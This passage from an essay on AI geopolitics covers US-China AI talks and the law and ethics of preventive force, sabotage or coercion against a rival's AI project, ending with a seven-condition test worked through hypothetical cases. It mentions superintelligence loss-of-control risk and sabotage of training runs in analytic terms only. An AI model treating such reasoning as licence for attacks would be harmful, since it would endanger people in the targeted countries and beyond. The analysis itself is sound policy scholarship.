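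His wording could mean that a person must take part in every military decision, or only in major operations. Either rule could become a formality if an officer approved whatever the machine recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

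Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes. The agreements stood as follows in late November:

| Subject | Basis | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Texts from both governments | What topics it must cover, and whether it will lead to any rules |
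| Incident channel | Texts from both governments | What counts as an incident, who runs the channel, what they must share and how quickly |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech, as something he expected | Which models and tests |
| People in military decisions | Bessent's account of the talks | What involvement requires and which actions are major |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks | Content, timing and enforcement |

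None of this is binding restraint in the sense used here. The governments have made political commitments to talk and to set up a channel, but the published wording on AI sets no limits on development and provides for no inspections or penalties. A government that left the dialogue would lose little except some goodwill.

The talks are closer to the diplomacy that Patell and Guest recommend. Frequent meetings give each side more chances to judge the other's aims, and officials could later use the dialogue to negotiate a firmer agreement. But the goodwill depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and he has about two years left in office. A Chinese planner worried about American intentions after a shift in power would have to consider Trump's successors.

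Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Calls to slow down and the case against limits

The diplomacy took place amid growing calls to slow AI development, including a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and a September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. He wrote that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path", according to VOA. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and went further, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

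A pause would reassure China by delaying the shift in power itself, whereas a promise would leave China to guess how the United States would behave after the shift. But Congress could stop only American developers, and China would still need a way to confirm that they had stopped. If China continued, it might take the lead, and American officials would then have the same fears the pause was meant to relieve in China.

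The Trump administration rejects limits chiefly because it wants to stay ahead. In June Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. In November he described the American lead as the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Trump objects that regulation would stifle a technology he considers "almost completely good". In his Shenzhen speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", a day before he announced the guardrails with Xi. These positions may be compatible if he objects mainly to rules that other countries would help write, but he has not explained how the guardrails would differ from such rules.

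China's public position is friendlier to international rules, though Xi has not offered to cap the power of Chinese models. He wants governments to coordinate standards and richer countries to help poorer ones use AI. His warning about national security suggests he would resist any arrangement that kept American chip controls in place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. If he is right, Chinese leaders have reason to refuse limits that would preserve the American lead, and American leaders to refuse any that would give China time to close it.

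## When preventive force or coercion could be justified

In the 2026 talks, neither the United States nor China accepted limits that the other could check, so each remained free to judge the other's AI projects. If either decided that a rival's project was intolerable, it would have to justify using force to stop it. In 1964 Robert Johnson found no such justification for attacking China's nuclear plants. Some people who fear superintelligence think the case for force would be stronger if a project endangered everyone.

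### The law on striking first

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Charter allows two exceptions. Under Article 42, the Security Council may take military action to maintain or restore peace. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has acted.

Read literally, Article 51 makes a state wait until an attack begins. Many lawyers think that an older customary right, which lets a state act slightly sooner, survived the Charter. They usually trace it to 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and seized and set fire to the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later told the British that they had to show that they had done nothing excessive and that their need for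 self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the standard and claimed to have met it.

Israel could not meet Webster's test for self-defence in 1981. It called its raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor self-defence, but the British delegate replied in Webster's terms that there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. All fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States, but the American delegate said her government objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. That left open whether the United States would accept a preventive attack as a last resort. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27* called the raid an act of aggression.

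In giving its reasons, the Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not, and that inspectors had found Iraq's safeguards satisfactory. It considered the raid a threat to the whole inspection system and affirmed every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. No treaty limits advanced AI, so a country that trains a powerful model breaks no comparable promise and could claim the same right to develop its technology.

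After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed a High-level Panel to review the rules on the use of force. Its report, the UN's *A more secure world* (2004), accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. If the threat is real but not imminent, such as a hostile government's work on nuclear weapons, the report said the state must take its evidence to the Security Council, which may authorise force at any stage. The Panel reasoned that "[a]llowing one to so act is to allow all" and considered it too dangerous to the international order to let states use preventive force on their own.

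According to a Hoover Institution critique, the Panel ignored the incentives that states respond to. This criticism has some merit for AI. The United States and China are both permanent members of the Council, so either can veto approval of an attack on itself, and the Panel's rule amounts to a ban on preventive force against the two leading AI powers. Council approval is realistic only for force against a weaker country that no permanent member wants to protect.

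Governments sometimes try to avoid that ban by stretching the word "imminent". In 2002, for example, the Bush administration proposed to act "preemptively" even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, points out that lawyers disagree about whether preemption is legal but agree that preventive war is illegal. Article 2(4) also covers threats, so if bombing a data centre would be illegal, threatening to bomb it would be too. This is a problem for the upper steps of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

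### Whether sabotage is a use of force

Whether a government can avoid Article 2(4) by choosing sabotage depends mainly on the damage. The *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, compares the scale and effects of such an operation with those of ordinary force. Malicious software that wrecked a data centre's cooling system and burned out its chips would probably count as a use of force, because a bomb could have done the same. Some of the lawyers thought even Stuxnet, which broke Iranian centrifuges, was serious enough to be an armed attack.

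Copying a rival's model would not be a use of force, although it might break other laws. Corrupting a training run is harder to classify, because it causes no injury or physical damage but the owner may lose months of work and hundreds of millions of dollars. Most accepted examples of force involve injury or physical damage, so such sabotage probably falls below the threshold. The law isn't settled, however, and France has said that a cyber operation with no physical effects could still be a use of force.

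Sabotage that falls short of force can still be illegal. International law bars states from coercing one another over matters that each is free to decide for itself, which currently include whether to develop AI. A state may respond to another's breach of international law with peaceful measures that would normally be unlawful, called countermeasures. Disrupting a secret training run might qualify, but only if a treaty had banned the run.

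The saboteur also has to consider how the victim may respond. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, so a state that suffers a lesser one has no right of self-defence under Article 51. The United States rejects that distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any illegal use of force. A Chinese official who planned an act of sabotage to stay below the Court's threshold for self-defence could therefore misjudge the American response.

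### Imminence and a sudden technical lead

The Panel reasoned that if a threat is not imminent and the Council refuses to act, there is by definition time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. A sudden lead in AI might be an exception. A rival could be months or years from attacking anyone, but its neighbours might have only weeks to act before it becomes unstoppable.

The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual* is that a state may act in its last window of opportunity, even some time before the attack, but only if the other side has committed itself to attacking. McMahan's Paralysis Case has the same structure. Your enemy learns that an illness will leave you helpless in a week, and you find his detailed plan to kill you then. The police do not believe you, and you have nowhere to go. McMahan thinks you may kill him now, although no attack is imminent. He regards imminence mainly as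 evidence, because an attack that is about to happen is usually more certain than one further off. Other evidence could take its place if it were equally strong.

AI could easily leave a state little time to act against a rival that has no plan to attack. A laboratory that automates its research may be about to give its government a decisive advantage, but that does not show that the government intends to attack, and the government itself may not know what it would do.

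David Luban, a philosopher of law, considers defining imminence by probability instead of time, so that an attack counts as imminent once its probability passes a threshold such as 80 per cent. In *Preventive War* (2004), he also shows how this could go wrong. If the chance of an attack is p in each year, the chance that it happens within N years is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of attacking each year, the cumulative chance of an attack passes 80 per cent after a little more than 15 years. But such a rival probably has no intention of attacking, and the total grows because governments change and accidents happen. Luban therefore refuses to add up the yearly risks and asks for evidence about the rival's record, policy and aims. Otherwise, a government that feared an AI-armed neighbour could call almost any lasting suspicion an "imminent" threat by looking further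 ahead.

In a 1997 environmental case, the International Court of Justice considered when a "grave and imminent peril" could excuse a state for breaking an international obligation. It said that even a distant peril may be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. That is a demanding standard for a forecast about superintelligence, and even a peril that met it would not excuse aggression.

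### Why a general right to prevention would be dangerous

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a state may fight before it is attacked if an enemy clearly intends to harm it, the enemy's active preparations make that intention dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel met this standard in 1967, when Egypt had massed troops on the Israeli border. He does not think a rival's growing strength is enough by itself, so he considers a preventive war over the balance of power unjust.

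The case for preventive war is that the state has something worth protecting and would do better to fight now than later. Walzer objects that if every state reasoned this way, there would be many pointless wars. As Luban reports the argument, Walzer also doubts that anyone could do the necessary calculation, because nobody can both fight a war and avoid it under the same conditions to compare the results. His deeper worry is that the argument makes killing an ordinary instrument of policy. Governments routinely build weapons, form alliances and fund new technology, and if such decisions could justify war, little would separate war from normal politics.

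Luban reaches the same conclusion by considering the consequences of adopting a general right to preventive war. Such a right, he argues, would permit too many wars, including between India and Pakistan, or between the United States and the Soviet Union whenever either had a temporary advantage. Leaders would have to judge distant dangers, which reasonable people disagree about and which people reason badly about when they are frightened. The right would also make rivals dangerous to each other even if they were not before.

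To see how the third fault would work with AI, suppose a rule lets a state attack when it sees at least a 30 per cent chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. If two states are nearly level and each gives the other a 40 per cent chance, the rule allows both to attack. Each knows that the other is allowed to attack, which gives it a new reason to strike quickly, even if neither had hostile plans. Because the rule applies to everyone, any state that advances far enough becomes a target, including the one that proposed the rule.

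McMahan adds that governments tend to choose criteria they would not accept from others. In 2003 the Bush administration pointed to Iraq's supposed weapons, its recent wars and its threatening language. Critics replied that the United States also had such weapons, had recently fought wars and was issuing threats.

Luban still allows a narrow exception for preventive war against a "rogue state", meaning one with a militaristic policy, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to do serious harm. His example is Germany in the 1930s, whose rearmament was alarming because of what Hitler had written and done. Luban says only the likely victim may act. If Iraq had been building nuclear weapons in 2003, Iran or Israel might have had a case for war, but the United States would not have.

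Luban also excludes economic threats. Japan depended on imported raw materials in 1941, and the American navy could cut them off. If a threat to prosperity could justify preventive war, he argues, it would have justified the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Whether the people attacked have done anything wrong

McMahan thinks preventive war is wrong for reasons beyond its bad consequences. He imagines a child whose rare combination of genes makes him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer. Locking the child up might protect others, but it would wrong him because he has done nothing yet. Similarly, the attacker in a preventive war kills soldiers who have not threatened anyone and who might have left the army before any later aggression.

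The objection weakens if the target has already committed an offence that makes a future attack more likely and helps to make it possible. McMahan's example is Iraq, which accepted a ban on certain weapons when it agreed to a ceasefire in 1991. If Iraq had secretly kept a large arsenal of them, the breach alone would not have justified a war, but the breach and the danger together might have.

Planning an attack can also make a state liable, and McMahan thinks there is a strong moral case that Israel's raid on Osirak was legitimate for that reason. He cites an Iraqi newspaper's statement that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy", and he writes that the raid caused no casualties. But Braut-Hegghammer concluded from later Iraqi sources that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid, and histories of the raid usually report that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French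 engineer died. McMahan was writing more than twenty years after the raid, with no urgent decision to make, and still relied on claims that now look doubtful. A government with only a few weeks to decide what to do about an AI project would probably do worse.

For AI, McMahan's argument gives treaties a moral role they lack in the simple model of preventive war. A researcher who trains a large model today has done nothing that would forfeit her protection from attack. If her government had promised to ban such training and then secretly ordered it, the officials responsible would have a weaker complaint against an attack, but the cleaners and electricians in the building would have as strong a complaint as before.

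### Making the attacker answer for its claims

Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), would permit some preventive attacks if the attacker had to answer for them. They start from the basic human rights of everyone affected, including people in the country under attack. Their procedure has several steps:

1. The state that wants to attack makes an agreement with a varied group of other states and presents its evidence to the Security Council.
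2. It accepts in advance that an impartial body will examine the facts after the attack.
3. The body considers whether the attacker's claims were accurate and its force proportionate. It also examines the claims of states that opposed the attack.
4. Whichever side was wrong faces penalties.
5. If the Council blocks the attack, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has accountability rules of its own.

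A powerful state might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it put assets in escrow beforehand. The Council could also agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, which would remove the veto. These rules would discourage governments from exaggerating a danger and expose those that ignored a real one.

The scheme would be harder to apply to AI. The attacker's best evidence might come from a spy inside the laboratory, whom it could not reveal to the Council without getting him caught. If the attack succeeded, the reviewers would have to decide how dangerous an unfinished model would have become. They could inspect surviving copies and records, but as Luban says of preventive war generally, nobody may ever learn whether the fear was correct. China would also have little reason to respect a coalition of democracies that approved an American attack on Chinese data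 centres.

Banta's *Grasping neither war nor peace* (2018) objects that such proposals pay too little attention to what follows a preventive war. A war is proportionate only if the peace afterwards is tolerable. The same concern applies to a successful strike on an AI project, since the target country might start again in secret, as Iraq did after Osirak.

In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later proposed that a state could authorise intervention on its own territory in advance, choosing who may intervene and under what conditions. They preferred this to the democratic coalition because it rests on the state's consent. The enforcement clause in MIRI's draft treaty does something similar between members. The clause's weakness is that a government that has broken the treaty may withdraw its consent, and lawyers disagree about whether its earlier consent would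 still count.

### Coercion for everyone's survival

The arguments so far concern a state that attacks to protect itself, but Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) concerns dangers to civilisation as a whole. Bostrom compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if invention continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

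The condition has three parts. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require every major state to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Such a world could end if a technology let powerful states do enormous harm and gave an advantage to whichever struck first. Bostrom thinks stronger global governance could remove this danger. If individuals could cause the devastation, the world would also need extremely effective policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone.

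Bostrom presents this argument as one consideration to weigh against others, including the danger of tyranny. It supports common institutions and does not justify an attack by any state on its own judgement. But a state could misuse it by claiming to save the world by crushing its rivals, since a single dominant power would also end the semi-anarchic condition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a more direct case for force in a March 2023 TIME essay. He expected superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted every advanced chip sold to be tracked, and a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the members should "be willing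 to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought states should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later clarified that he meant conventional strikes by states, not a nuclear first strike or violence by individuals.

Yudkowsky's conclusion follows fairly naturally from his premise. If a training run will almost certainly kill everyone, including the people in the country that hosts it, then a war that many people survive is the lesser evil. Someone who puts the risk at 1 or 2 per cent, or expects warning signs first, would consider the same airstrike reckless. Most governments have not accepted the premise, and a strike would not persuade them to.

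He proposes enforcing an agreed rule, not having one country win the race by bombing the others. Outsiders can partly check whether a state is enforcing the rule or denying a rival an advantage. An enforcer obeys the rule itself, lets its target avoid attack by complying, and stops attacking once the banned work stops. A state that bombs a foreign data centre while it trains a larger model at home is protecting its lead, even if it says it is preventing extinction.

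Countries that refuse to join complicate the distinction. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and Article 103 of the Charter gives the Charter priority over other treaties, so members could not create a right to bomb an outsider by agreeing among themselves. They also could not legally force the outsider to sign, because a treaty obtained by an illegal threat of force is void under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Yudkowsky's proposal would therefore need Security Council approval or a change in the law, unless states decided that survival mattered more than legality. His moral argument still applies to outsiders, because a country that stays out of the treaty can endanger people inside it.

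### When a rival is about to deploy

In *The rival AI deployment problem*, Belfield imagines a state that must choose how to respond to convincing evidence that a rival is more than 75 per cent likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. He assumes that advanced AI arrives suddenly, that governments control it, and that the state knows the rival's programme well. He finds sudden arrival less plausible than gradual change, but assumes it because it makes the conflict clearer.

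The state can acquiesce, threaten coercion, or negotiate before deployment. Acquiescence avoids a fight but lets the rival decide how safe the system must be and how to use it. Belfield thinks great powers are unlikely to accept that, although the Soviet Union dissolved without fighting a major war. Coercion could begin with sanctions, perhaps including a cutoff of cloud computing, then move to sabotage and finally to military strikes. Each step might only delay a determined rival and could escalate further than intended.

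Belfield considers an agreement the least bad choice. It would have to cover how the developer proves that the system is safe and which goals the system may pursue, since many states would object to a perfectly controlled AI that served someone else's ideology. He calls this negotiation a "short reflection". The agreement could be enforced with a method used for some nuclear weapons, which have locks that require two people to act together. Two states could hold similar keys to a large AI project, so that neither could start certain uses alone. Belfield is not sure that such measures would solve the commitment problem.

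He accepts some threats, if states make them very carefully and use them to bring the rival back to negotiations. A reader who commented on the essay went further, arguing that a developer would accept limits mainly because other countries might band together and invade. This is close to Hendrycks and Khoja's view that threats must come first. But threatening to invade is plainly illegal without Security Council approval, and it gives the developer a reason to finish before the coalition forms.

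### A test for hard cases

No court or government has adopted a test for preventive force against AI, but the arguments above suggest one with seven conditions. Several come from the High-level Panel's criteria for the Council, and most of the rest come from Luban, McMahan, and Buchanan and Keohane.

- **Gravity:** the feared harm is mass death or the loss of a people's basic freedom. Lost markets and prestige don't count.
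- **Probability:** independent evidence makes the harm likely, and covers what the rival intends or is recklessly risking as well as what it can do.
- **Last resort:** peaceful measures have failed, or would clearly fail in the time available.
- **Likely success:** the attack would prevent the harm for long enough to matter.
- **Proportionality:** the attacker uses the least force that would work, and expects to do less harm than it prevents, including through escalation.
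- **Authority:** someone other than the attacker has approved the action under rules that the target accepted, or the Security Council has.
- **Equal application:** the attacker obeys the same limits and would accept the same treatment in the target's place.

A government has to assess the gravity of a threat separately from its probability. If it multiplied the two, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would count as 8,000 expected deaths, and the government could justify a good deal of violence with numbers that nobody can check. Counting future generations would make those numbers far larger.

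#### A rival's commercial lead

Suppose a company in country B releases a model about a year ahead of anything in country A. The company wins most of the world market, and A's economists expect years of slower growth. B has made no threats, and no treaty limits its work.

An attack by A on B fails nearly every condition, starting with gravity. A can instead invest more, restrict its exports or copy B's methods where the law allows. A's best argument, that B's commercial lead may become a military one, could be made about any successful technology, and under equal application A's own rivals could make it too. If B later starts to threaten its neighbours, A will have a different case.

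#### A verified secret breach of a treaty

In another case, B has signed a treaty that, like MIRI's draft, limits training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A defector hands over documents about a hidden data centre, and inspectors confirm that 20,000 H100 chips have been training a banned model there for six weeks. B's government refuses to stop the training.

If the chips run at the speed the draft assumes, they have performed about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is more than 70 times the limit but less than some developers used for their leading models in 2025. This is certainly a breach, though how dangerous it is remains uncertain. The danger may be grave if B has found much more efficient methods or has built several such sites. The members should find out whether B has done either before they use force. Meanwhile, they could stop supplying B with chips and disrupt the training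 run as a countermeasure.

If B has no nuclear weapons, continues to refuse and is clearly close to something dangerous, a limited strike could pass the test. The treaty body would have to approve it, and the members would have to be keeping the limits themselves. The same strike on a nuclear power is much harder to defend. Suppose the project has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a strike would halve that chance. The strike would save 40 million lives on average. If it also has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, the average death toll from war is 50 million, more than the strike saves. At a 2 per cent chance of war, that toll falls to 20 million, and the strike saves more lives than it takes. These numbers are invented, and officials would have little basis for choosing between 2 and 5 per cent.

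#### An unverified report of an intelligence explosion

The last case is the most dangerous. A spy reports that a laboratory in B has fully automated its research and expects a decisive lead within eight weeks. There is no treaty and no inspection.

Suppose that before a source reported an intelligence explosion at B, A put the chance of one at 5 per cent. Such a source would report a real explosion 80 per cent of the time, but 10 per cent of the time would report one that was not happening, because of rumours, boasting or deception. The report raises the probability to only about 30 per cent (0.04 ÷ 0.135). A second, independent source of the same quality would raise it to about 77 per cent. Even then, A would know only that the explosion was probably real. If A thought B had an even chance of using its lead to dominate others, the chance of that domination would be below 40 per cent.

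An attack based on this evidence fails the test on probability, and probably on last resort too, since A has not yet asked B for an explanation or an inspection. The Security Council can meet within hours, but disagreement prevents it from authorising force, and more time would not remove a great power's veto. A could offer to pause its own leading project while inspectors visited both sides. This would require some sacrifice from A and would test B's intentions better than a strike. If B refused, that would add to A's evidence but not settle the matter.

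Covert sabotage that delayed the project for a few weeks would do much less harm, and some people would accept weaker evidence for it. A would still probably break the law, and if it acted on the first source alone, it would be wrong about seven times in ten.

### Where the positions part

The table below shows roughly what the main positions imply about military attacks in these cases. Walzer, Luban, McMahan, and Buchanan and Keohane were not writing about AI, so their rows are inferences from their general arguments.

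| Position | Commercial lead | Verified breach | Unverified report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Panel | No | Only if the Council approves | Only if the Council approves |
| Walzer | No | Only with hostile intent and active preparation | No |
| Luban | No | Only against a rogue state, and only by its likely victim | No |
| McMahan | No | Possibly, if the breach creates a serious enough threat | No, because the evidence is too weak |
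| Buchanan and Keohane | No | Yes, if the evidence holds up and the attacker accepts review | Not until others have examined the evidence |
| Yudkowsky | Not to protect a market, though he would ban the training everywhere | Yes | Possibly, since he would act on intelligence once a ban existed |

The widest disagreement is over accidents. Walzer and Luban look for a hostile government, but a government that might lose control of its AI need not be hostile, and may sincerely believe that its system will cure diseases. Luban considers a similar problem with pollution. Poison that drifts across a border kills people just as terrorists do, but if deadly side effects could justify preventive war, any state that released large amounts of greenhouse gas might become a target. He therefore limits his exception to deliberate threats of attack, so it would not cover a careless AI developer.

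Yudkowsky would reply that pollution does its damage slowly and leaves survivors who can change the policy, while a single superintelligence might leave none. McMahan's theory could support either side. He makes liability depend on responsibility for an unjust threat, and a government that knowingly exposes foreigners to a serious chance of extinction without asking them arguably poses such a threat already. But a government that honestly believes the risk is negligible is harder to blame. The argument for using force against that government would depend on whether it had good reason to know better, and experts currently disagree too widely about the danger for other states to prove that it did.
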